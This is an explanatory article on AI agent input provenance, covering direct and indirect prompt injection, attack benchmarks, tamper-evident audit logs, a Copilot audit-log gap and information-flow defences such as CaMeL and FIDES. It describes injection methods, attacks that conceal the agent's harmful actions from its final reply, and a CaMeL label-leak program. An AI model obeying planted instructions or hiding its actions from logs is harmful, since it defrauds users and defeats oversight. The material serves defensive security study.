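# Provenance of AI agent inputs: prompt injection, untrusted data and the attribution of agent decisions

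## AI agents, their inputs and the question of why they acted

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as an email client, a browser or a payment system and reading what they return until it has finished a task. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user. Anyone can put up a web page or send an email, and text from either can change what the agent does next. The provenance of an agent's inputs is where each piece of text came from and how it passed through the run. Companies that run agents want provenance records so that they can stop a bad action before it takes effect. When they fail to stop one, somebody has to work out why the agent acted and who should answer for it. How far the records can help with either task is disputed.

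### The loop and the context

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. Some agents then fetch documents from a database, and some write out a chain of reasoning. Next, the model produces a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the amount and account number for a payment. Software outside the model runs the call. The result goes back to the model, and the loop starts again.

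All of this text ends up in the context. *RAISED* (2026), a proposal for training models to resist hostile text, defines the context before each turn as the system prompt, the list of tools, the user's request, and every action and result up to that point. An agent keeps all of these in one memory, with textual separators between the parts, whereas conventional programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input. Wang and colleagues grade the parts by trust, counting system and user prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieval databases and training data as somewhere between. The analyst assigns those grades, but the model receives only one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes.

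### Prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the directions and print something else, and GPT-3 did so. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the weakness "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types code into a web form and the database behind it runs the code. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation of instructions and data in language models. By April 2023 he had updated the post to say that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

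Goodside's example is direct prompt injection, in which somebody types the hostile text to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker never touches the system but plants instructions in material the model is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. Greshake and colleagues showed this working against Bing's GPT-4 chat, where text on a page affected the model even though a human reader could not see it. They also described injections that copy themselves into an assistant's stored memory and so outlast the session. The user in these cases is innocent and usually unaware of the attack.

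### Why the model has no firm boundary

Several security specialists now think that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is harmful because it suggests that a clean fix is coming. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. On this view, filters, special training and markings around untrusted text all try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that an outsider can persuade to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ariel Fogel of the security group OWASP made much the same argument in a June 2026 talk, reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP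 Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags that mark its source, such as the user, a tool result or the model's own reasoning. To test what the tags do, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from a model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening and found that style affected the results more than the tags did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when user tags surrounded the whole conversation. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share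 of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build this separation into a model's architecture, uses a test set of 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated command into either the instructions or the data and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out the command when it appears in the instructions but not when it appears in the data.

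Even a perfect score would not settle the matter for agents, because tool results often contain instructions that the agent ought to follow. *RAISED* gives the example of a site that tells visitors to enter a code from their inbox. An agent that ignored every such instruction would be useless. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) states the subtler rule that designers want, which is that outside content may inform a task but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it. Applying that rule requires deciding, line by line, what counts as a departure.

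### An invoice with several explanations

Suppose a small firm uses an agent for its accounts. The user writes, "Pay the March invoice from Marlow Paper." The agent reads an email, a directory and a note, and then sends £4,200 to an account ending 9082.

| Input | Who could have written it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user | An order to pay the invoice, with no account number |
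| The invoice email | The supplier, or anyone able to forge or alter its mail | The amount, the account ending 9082, and a line asking customers to use these new bank details |
| The supplier directory | The firm's finance staff | The account ending 4417 |
| A stored note, eight months old | The agent, during an earlier task | "Marlow is changing banks. Take details from the invoice, not the directory." |

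Perhaps nothing went wrong. Marlow may have changed banks again, and an invoice is the normal place to look for payment details. People often delegate this way. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks "param-open", meaning that the user names the action and leaves the agent to read the details from the content.

Alternatively, an attacker may have written the line about new bank details, and the agent followed it. That would be indirect prompt injection, even though honest suppliers routinely write the same sentence. An attacker could also have left the wording alone and changed only the digits. In that case the agent followed no planted instruction, and a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have paid the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that false data can poison a tool call's arguments even when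 the agent ignores every outside instruction.

Another possible explanation is that the agent trusted the email because of the note, which was good advice eight months ago, when the directory was out of date. Finance staff have since corrected the directory, but nobody deleted the note. (If the note itself came from a hostile email last summer, "stale memory" is the wrong name for it.) The model may also have looked up the right number and then copied the wrong one. More than one of these explanations may be true. For example, the forged email and the note may have misled the agent only in combination.

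### What happened, what influenced it, what justified it

The question "Why did the agent pay that account?" combines several questions that need different evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, calls for a framework that separates what happened, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports it. The software around the model can directly log what happened. Whether an input influenced the action is mostly a counterfactual question, so an investigator has to remove or alter the input, run the step again and see whether the action changes. To judge support, someone has to compare the contents of the evidence with the claim.

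The firm's log lists three reads and one payment, with their arguments and times, and places the note immediately before the payment. Even if the log is completely accurate, it does not establish that the note made any difference. For this reason, the survey by Wang and colleagues does not treat order in time as a relation between steps.

Suppose an investigator reruns the decision without the note, and the agent pays 4417 every time. This shows that the note influenced the payment. Its influence was implicit because the payment contains no digits from the note, whereas the agent copied the number directly from the email. The investigator now knows that the note mattered but still cannot tell whether 9082 belongs to Marlow. In the survey's words, a false memory item can "cause an action while supporting nothing".

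Finally, suppose that someone in finance phones Marlow and learns that 9082 is genuine, so the money went to the right place. The agent still lacked good grounds when it paid, because its unverified email conflicted with a staff-maintained directory. The phone call also does not show whether the agent weighed the two sources or never took in the directory. If the account had belonged to a thief, the payment would clearly have been wrong, but the firm would still not know whether a planted sentence, altered digits or the old note had determined the agent's choice.

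Wang and colleagues, in the same survey, rank an agent's own statement of its reasons as the weakest kind of provenance, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. A hijacked agent may also give a misleading report, so its final reply is poor evidence of whether it was hijacked. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which attackers usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep every trace of it out of the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

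### How researchers measure attack success

Most of the numbers in this field come from tests in which the researchers planted the injections themselves. The standard test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace has user tasks and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a text file. In one injection task, the attacker's goal is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. The test pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, so the bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all of the growth is in the office suite.

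After each run, code checks the state of the simulated world, including which payments left the account and which emails went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They measure usefulness as well as security, since an agent that refused to make any payments would be secure but unable to complete users' payment tasks. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite the injection and without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker gets what the injection asked for.

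A low attack success rate can be misleading. *Render Before Reading* (2026) counts success strictly, when the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and also loosely, when the agent merely attempts it. In one set of trials, no attacks succeeded, but according to the logs, agents had often put off payments whose details the user had left vague. They would probably have put off paying an honest invoice too. In their study of injection threats, Wang and colleagues find that this problem is more widespread. Many defences do well on existing tests because they suppress outside content, but do badly on tasks where the agent has to rely on it.

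Testing with fixed attacks also makes defences look stronger than they are. Ma and colleagues built a version of AgentDojo that rewrites its injections based on which ones succeed. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, let through 28% of the attacks in this version. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) observes that no benchmark can show that a defence stops every possible attack.

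Recent models resist prompt injection far better than the ones AgentDojo first tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded. The Decoder reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, and in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

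These rates are of little use in explaining the payment to Marlow. They measure how often an agent goes wrong when it is given an injection. The firm has to work back from an odd payment to its cause, so it would also need to know how often attackers write to it and how often the agent errs without an injection. Nor does the firm know where an attacker's text might have entered the context, as a tester does after putting it there.

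### Four views of what an explanation requires

There is no agreement on what the firm would need to explain the payment. One view is that it needs complete records that nobody can alter undetected, so that an investigator can reconstruct the run. Another is that it needs taint labels, marks that follow untrusted data through the run, so that the payment is marked as containing a number from an outside email. A third is that it needs counterfactual tests, since on this view an input explains an action only if changing the input would have changed the action. The fourth is that it needs to establish whether the application's rules gave an invoice email, rather than the supplier directory, authority over where the money went.

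## The case for complete, tamper-evident records

The main argument for complete records is that a company cannot hold anyone to account for an action it cannot reconstruct. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument from an ordinary office case. An agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. If its software recorded only the names of the tools and the times of the calls, the company cannot answer these questions, however well the model usually behaves.

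Nian and colleagues want agent systems to be accountable, meaning that an auditor can decide whether a system complied with the rules and assign responsibility if it did not. They hold that this requires every such system to be auditable, which means keeping enough trustworthy evidence. Safer models and better blocking don't remove this need, in their view, because many failures start outside the model, for example with an updated tool or a human approval, and because people will want to know why the software blocked one action and allowed another.

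Other ways of explaining an action also depend on records. To rerun the payment to Marlow without the old note, an investigator needs the exact text the model received. Someone who thinks the invoice email had no authority to determine the account number still has to show that the number came from the email. A person can therefore believe that an explanation requires more than records and still want the records first.

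### A run drawn as a graph

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) data model that is the standard way to record provenance. The model predates AI agents. It describes provenance using entities, activities and agents, connected by a handful of relations. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. The term is therefore much broader than "AI agent" and covers people and organisations as well as running software.

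| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another by transformation, updating or construction |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another activity generated |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity |
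| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility |

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended this vocabulary to language models. An AI agent becomes one kind of PROV agent. Each call to the model is an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response, which is attributed to the AI agent. Each run of a tool is another activity, informed by one or more model calls. Programmers add a short marker to a tool's code and a wrapper around the model, and the software records inputs, outputs, prompts and responses as the agent works.

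Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a language model chooses the next control setting from options that a physics simulation has scored. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the part. An engineer can use the graph to trace a strange decision back to the prompt and response behind it, or forward to the layers it affected. In a preliminary evaluation, Souza and colleagues demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, but did not measure how often they find the true cause of an error.

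The payment to Marlow looks like this in PROV's notation, without times and type declarations. The firm's AI agent is "assistant", and "prompt" stands for the agent's whole context when it made the decision.

```
actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, user)

wasAttributedTo(request, user)
wasAttributedTo(directory, finance_staff)
wasAttributedTo(note, assistant)

wasDerivedFrom(prompt, request)
wasDerivedFrom(prompt, email)
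wasDerivedFrom(prompt, directory)
wasDerivedFrom(prompt, note)

used(model_call, prompt)
wasGeneratedBy(response, model_call)
wasAttributedTo(response, assistant)

wasInformedBy(payment_tool, model_call)
wasAssociatedWith(payment_tool, assistant)
wasGeneratedBy(payment, payment_tool)
```

An investigator reads this graph from the bottom up, from the payment through the tool, the model call and the prompt to the four inputs. If the note turns out to be bad advice, the firm can also follow the graph in the other direction to find every other payment whose prompt included it.

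The email has no attribution line. The firm has a sender's address, but someone could have forged it, so naming Marlow as the author would record a guess as fact.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues work out what a record must contain from the verdict an auditor wants to reach, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection on the evidence. Each part of the verdict requires the record to meet a separate condition, and a record can meet four of these conditions but fail the fifth.

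| Condition | What it lets an auditor establish | A record of the Marlow payment that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It lists a payment but leaves out the account number |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | It leaves out a first attempt that a check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | It has no place for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the payment tool but not the user who set the task |
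| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | An administrator could have edited it without trace |

For most of the conditions, Nian and colleagues measure separately whether evidence exists and whether it is good enough to use. A log can include every relevant action and still be almost useless if each entry gives only the name of a tool. Missing context is easier to overlook. In their email case, the agent might first have tried to send a different message, been blocked, rewritten the message and then got a human to approve it. A log with only the final email would make this possible evasion of the rules look compliant. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

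The paper's one formal proposition concerns rules that software can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking such a rule against a record gives one of three results: comply, violate or undecidable. The result is undecidable if a field that the rule requires is missing from the record of every step that could have supplied it. The proof is one line, since a decision requires every one of those fields and at least one is absent.

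Suppose Marlow's customer has a rule that finance staff must approve every payment before it goes out. To check this, an auditor needs the time of the payment, the name of the approver and the time of the approval. The firm's log has the payment to 9082, with its time and all its arguments, but the software has no field for approvals. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether someone approved the payment by phone or nobody approved it. The same is true of every other payment in the log, and recording the model's output in more detail would not help. If the software had written "approver: none", the auditor could call the payment a violation. The auditor can use the same log to check a second rule, which caps payments at £5,000, and the £4,200 payment complies with it.

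Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result. Their definition is also slightly too strict. If the firm required approval only above £5,000, a payment of £4,200 would clearly comply, yet under the proposition its compliance would be "undecidable" because a required field is missing. The result is still a useful warning to whoever designs the log, because nobody can add the field for past payments after a dispute begins.

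The framework covers only mechanical rules. It does not cover "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer" or the rule that outside content may not authorise a departure from the task. Even if a record met all five conditions, auditors could still disagree about whether the line on new bank details was information or an instruction.

### How a record exposes tampering

The fifth condition, integrity, supports the other four, because a complete log is poor evidence if its owner could have rewritten it. Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries aren't cryptographically linked. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, so that outsiders can check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

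A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so h₃ depends on entry 3 and h₂, and h₄ depends on entry 4 and h₃. If someone later edits entry 3, h₃ no longer matches, and neither do the later fingerprints. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute them all. Signatures make this harder because the signer produces each one with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

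*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed and chained log in which changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments were all detected at that entry. Deletions from the end of the log went undetected, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If the payment to 9082 were the last entry, an employee could remove it and the log would still pass every check.

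One remedy is to deposit the latest fingerprint at intervals somewhere the log's owner does not control, which protects everything up to the most recent deposit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares several such places and favours a public blockchain, because it requires no prior agreement between the parties and lets anyone with the disclosed data and proof verify the record, although it costs more per event than the alternatives. Adding a signature later cannot show that the log was unchanged before it was signed.

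*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies the same tools to the text an agent acts on. In this design, every prompt is a signed object containing its text, an identifier, a link to the prompt it came from and a set of permissions. When the agent turns "analyse quarterly sales" into "search this report for revenue", the new prompt carries its parent's signature and a copy of the user's original request. It also inherits the parent's permissions and can only narrow them, so if the original request ruled out reading credentials, no later step can allow it.

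The second device, authenticated context, protects the agent's accumulated history. The history belongs to one named user or agent, and every approved step updates its fingerprint by the formula Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result), where σ is the signature on the request that authorised the step and ‖ means joining end to end. A sequence number stops anyone from reusing an old signed request. If an attacker adds a line to the stored history declaring the user an administrator, the fingerprints no longer match.

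A signature shows where a piece of text came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true or safe to act on. If the forged invoice arrived after the firm had installed all of this, the mail tool would fetch the email and sign the result, and the software would add it to the chain. Every check would correctly pass, because the mailbox did contain those words. If Marlow signed its invoices, a crude forgery would fail, but an attacker who had taken over Marlow's billing system would also have Marlow's key.

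Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge this, writing that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". They also report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms. That figure deserves some caution, because they built the system on the platform of Rajagopalan's employer, MACAW Security, and the paper leaves its full evaluation to appendices promised on acceptance. Several of its representative attacks also try to reach things that the rules already forbid, such as password files, whereas the firm's agent has permission to pay a supplier.

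### What good records cost, and how rare they are

Recording tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues draw on Aegis, a firewall that some of them built, which intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis scans the call's arguments, applies the company's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed, chained log entry. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls, whereas a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

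Scanning and communication probably account for most of that time, because record-keeping alone takes far less. *Agent Flight Recorder* measured a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for its full set of protections. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a heavier design, with sealed records that an investigator can replay, and reports about 2.7 milliseconds of added time per execution. That overhead was 66% on the smallest task and about 4% on large batches. These figures show that the mechanism runs, but not whether it withstands an attacker.

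Storage is a larger burden. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that a run with a thousand recorded transfers would produce about half a megabyte of audit records, so a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte. These records contain mostly identifiers, labels and fingerprints. The firm also has to keep the original emails and documents, in separate storage, because nobody can rerun a decision from fingerprints. That means holding private data for longer, which conflicts with the duty in many privacy laws to hold as little as possible. The firm could remove the sensitive parts, but a verifier may need them.

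The evidence that current systems fall short is uneven. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, in which their own code-analysis tool produced 617 security findings. It classed 269 as critical, and 64% of all the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues offer the scan as indirect evidence, reasoning that a project without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. The count may be inflated, because when a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

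The survey of agent tracing by Wang and colleagues gives better support. It compared observability and provenance systems and found no mention of tamper-evident or signed traces in their descriptions. A trace without such protection is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. That is fine for a programmer fixing a bug, but not for a customer in dispute with the company that ran the agent. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue tested a complete chain from evidence and tool results through memory to the final action and its repair.

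The positive case is also incomplete. Nian and colleagues built the scanner, the firewall and the method for recovering lost records themselves, and tested each one separately. They have not yet measured all five conditions on a single deployed system with a known violation and reached a verdict.

### When the logs are gone

Records also get separated from what they describe. When someone pastes an agent's output into a report, for example, the log stays on a server that the reader cannot reach. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a record into the wording itself when several agents write parts of one text.

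A language model scores every possible next token and then picks among the likely ones. In this method, each agent has a secret key that determines a small, patterned adjustment to those scores. The adjustments leave a statistical trace across many tokens. An auditor with a registry of the keys moves a window along the finished text and calculates how well each agent's pattern fits. The auditor marks a boundary between agents' passages where the fit changes sharply.

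In tests with four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Identifying the agent responsible for an error was much harder. The researchers took transcripts in which one agent had made a known error, removed the agents' names, reconstructed which agent wrote what, and then tried to identify the one that made the error. They were right in 22% to 24% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods.

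The method requires every agent to cooperate while it is writing. The tests covered ordinary damage to the text, such as missing names and redactions, but not an attacker trying to erase the signal. The method also identifies only the writer. A single agent handled the Marlow payment, so the firm would learn that this agent wrote the payment order but nothing about the email or the note.

### The files missing from Copilot's log

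An obvious objection to relying on records is that a log can omit events because of its design or a bug. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file and summarise it for a user without the audit log naming the file. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he noticed the problem while testing a product that depended on the log, and concluded that the gap could arise by accident as well as deliberately. An employee about to join a competitor could have used the gap to go through company files unnoticed.

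Korman reported the problem to Microsoft when he found it on 4 July. Microsoft rated it "important" and told him that a full fix would be out on 17 August. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that lets customers track a vulnerability, because Microsoft said the fix would reach them automatically. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers, even though their logs for earlier months might be incomplete. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

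The fix seems to have worked. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a follow-up test in which the audit record listed the files that Copilot had consulted. Microsoft's separate compliance records of Copilot interactions listed them too. Because the test took place after the fix, it doesn't show whether the compliance records would have included the files missing from earlier audit records.

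This failure is worse than the missing approval field, because an auditor who finds no such field can see that the log can't show whether an action was approved. An auditor checking the Copilot log for access to a confidential file would have found none and might have wrongly reported that nobody had opened it. Hash chains and signatures would not have helped, because they only protect entries that the software has already written.

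Supporters of complete records can reply that every tool call should have to pass through the recorder, and that calls should fail when it is not working. *Mandato* (2026) takes this position and treats any missing entry as a defect, however rare. Its test plan is to crash parts of the recorder on purpose and check whether the log contains 100% of the calls that the tools received. No results have been published yet. The comparison with an independent record is the valuable part, because omissions cannot be detected from the log alone. Even so, such a recorder would miss an agent that reached a file without going through it.

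### Text that was present and text that mattered

Even a perfect record of the Marlow payment would not show whether the old note changed what the agent did. The earlier graph is the same whether the agent paid 9082 because of the note or would have paid it anyway.

Moreau and Missier anticipated the problem in 2013. In their example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the picture, but people wouldn't normally say the picture derives from that paint. They conclude that derivation requires some influence as well as a chain of use and production. PROV deliberately does not specify how to establish that influence. The firm could add a line stating that the payment derives from the note, but the line would record somebody's judgement.

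More detailed logging does not solve this, because no level of detail records dependence. In their survey, Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers of auditable agents to log at the level of steps and put the remaining resources into the ability to replay decisions and a careful procedure for judging whether the evidence supported them.

The gap is wide for language models because each call takes in the whole context at once. Souza and colleagues want to use their graph to find which input data led an agent to a particular decision, but such a query returns everything that fed into the step. For the Marlow payment, it returns the request, the email, the directory and the note. If an agent had spent the day working through a full inbox, the query could return every message it had read.

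## The case for labelling data by source as the agent runs

Some researchers want the software around the model to label every value with its source as it enters, keep the label when the agent copies or combines values, and check a rule before each tool call, so that the firm doesn't have to work out afterwards which of four inputs, or which message in a whole inbox, affected a payment. If the number 9082 reaches the payment tool with the label "outside email", the software can block the payment.

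In the most ambitious version of this approach, developers build the agent so that untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses the tool calls. An investigator then doesn't need to ask whether a hostile email changed that model's choice. Filters and special training only make a successful attack less likely, whereas a fixed rule applied to a correct label gives the same result however the attacker words the message.

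### How labels combine

Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control, and it is much older than language models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, build on the lattice model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. A lattice, for this purpose, is a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining any two of them. The simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", so trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. When a program combines two values, the result gets their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both:

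```
T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U
```

One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that labels can also name people. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the join of two labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of the two. An integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data, and the join keeps everyone on either list.

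In the Marlow case, the user's request and the supplier directory are T and the invoice email is U. The old note is harder to label because the agent wrote it. Its label should be the join of the labels of everything the agent had read by then, so if that included a supplier's email, the note is U.

Language models make the join rule very costly. When an ordinary program adds two numbers, it is clear what went into the sum. With a model, which takes in its whole context at once, the safe assumption is that the output depends on everything:

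```
request ⊔ directory ⊔ email ⊔ note  =  T ⊔ T ⊔ U ⊔ U  =  U
```

Once the agent has opened the email, everything it writes is untrusted. If only trusted calls may move money, the software will block a payment to 9082, but it will also block a payment to 4417, the number in the firm's own directory. It will even block an unrelated payment later in the same session. CaMeL and FIDES are designs that try to keep the rule without blocking legitimate payments.

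### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A privileged model decides on the tool calls but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that CaMeL ended a period of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

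CaMeL's privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the Marlow payment, it might write this:

```
invoice = find_email("Marlow Paper, March invoice")
amount  = quarantined_model("What amount is due?", invoice)
account = look_up_supplier("Marlow Paper").account
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model, then has the quarantined model read it and return £4,200. The interpreter stores that value with its sources and permitted readers, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls the value's capabilities. Before the payment, it passes the tool call, its arguments and their capabilities to a policy, a small Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". TechSpot reports that the interpreter can also prompt the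 user to confirm a sensitive action.

Under this plan the money goes to account 4417 whatever the email contains, although a forger could still inflate the amount. If the privileged model had planned to take the account number from the invoice, 9082 would have been labelled as coming from the email. A policy that requires a trusted account number would have stopped the payment.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a new one. The protection this gives depends on which branches the plan contains. When Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a task that amounted to following a file's instructions exactly, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. With the policies off, whoever controlled the file could choose any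 of those branches.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking itself. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so a skipped line can leak a secret. A program along these lines would do it, if `balance` is secret:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

When the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the fourth line, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. CaMeL also leaks information because it retries failed plans in ordinary code outside the interpreter. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so a program that keeps retrying can extract the secret one bit at a time.

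CaMeL has no theorem that rules out such leaks, so Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, and proved by computer that secret inputs cannot affect a program's public outputs. The proof does not cover what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It completed 32 of 48 runs without its policies and 18 of 48 with them. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but many of those attacks would have failed anyway. Labels matter in only 47 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, because in the other 97 the attacker needs a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

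Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on multi-agent systems. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test cannot show whether CaMeL makes a model that strong any more secure.

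### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the context

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to keep the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. Each tool result arrives with a label. If showing the result to the model would raise the label of the context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise the model sees the full result.

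In the Marlow case, the model would receive the directory entry, including 4417, but only a placeholder for the email's body. It could use a quarantined model to extract the amount into a second variable, then call the payment tool with 4417 and the name of that variable. FIDES fills in the real amount just before the call runs. The tool call and each of its arguments have separate labels, so the firm can require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount. Costa and colleagues give a similar example of a message whose recipient must be trusted but whose text may come from a web search.

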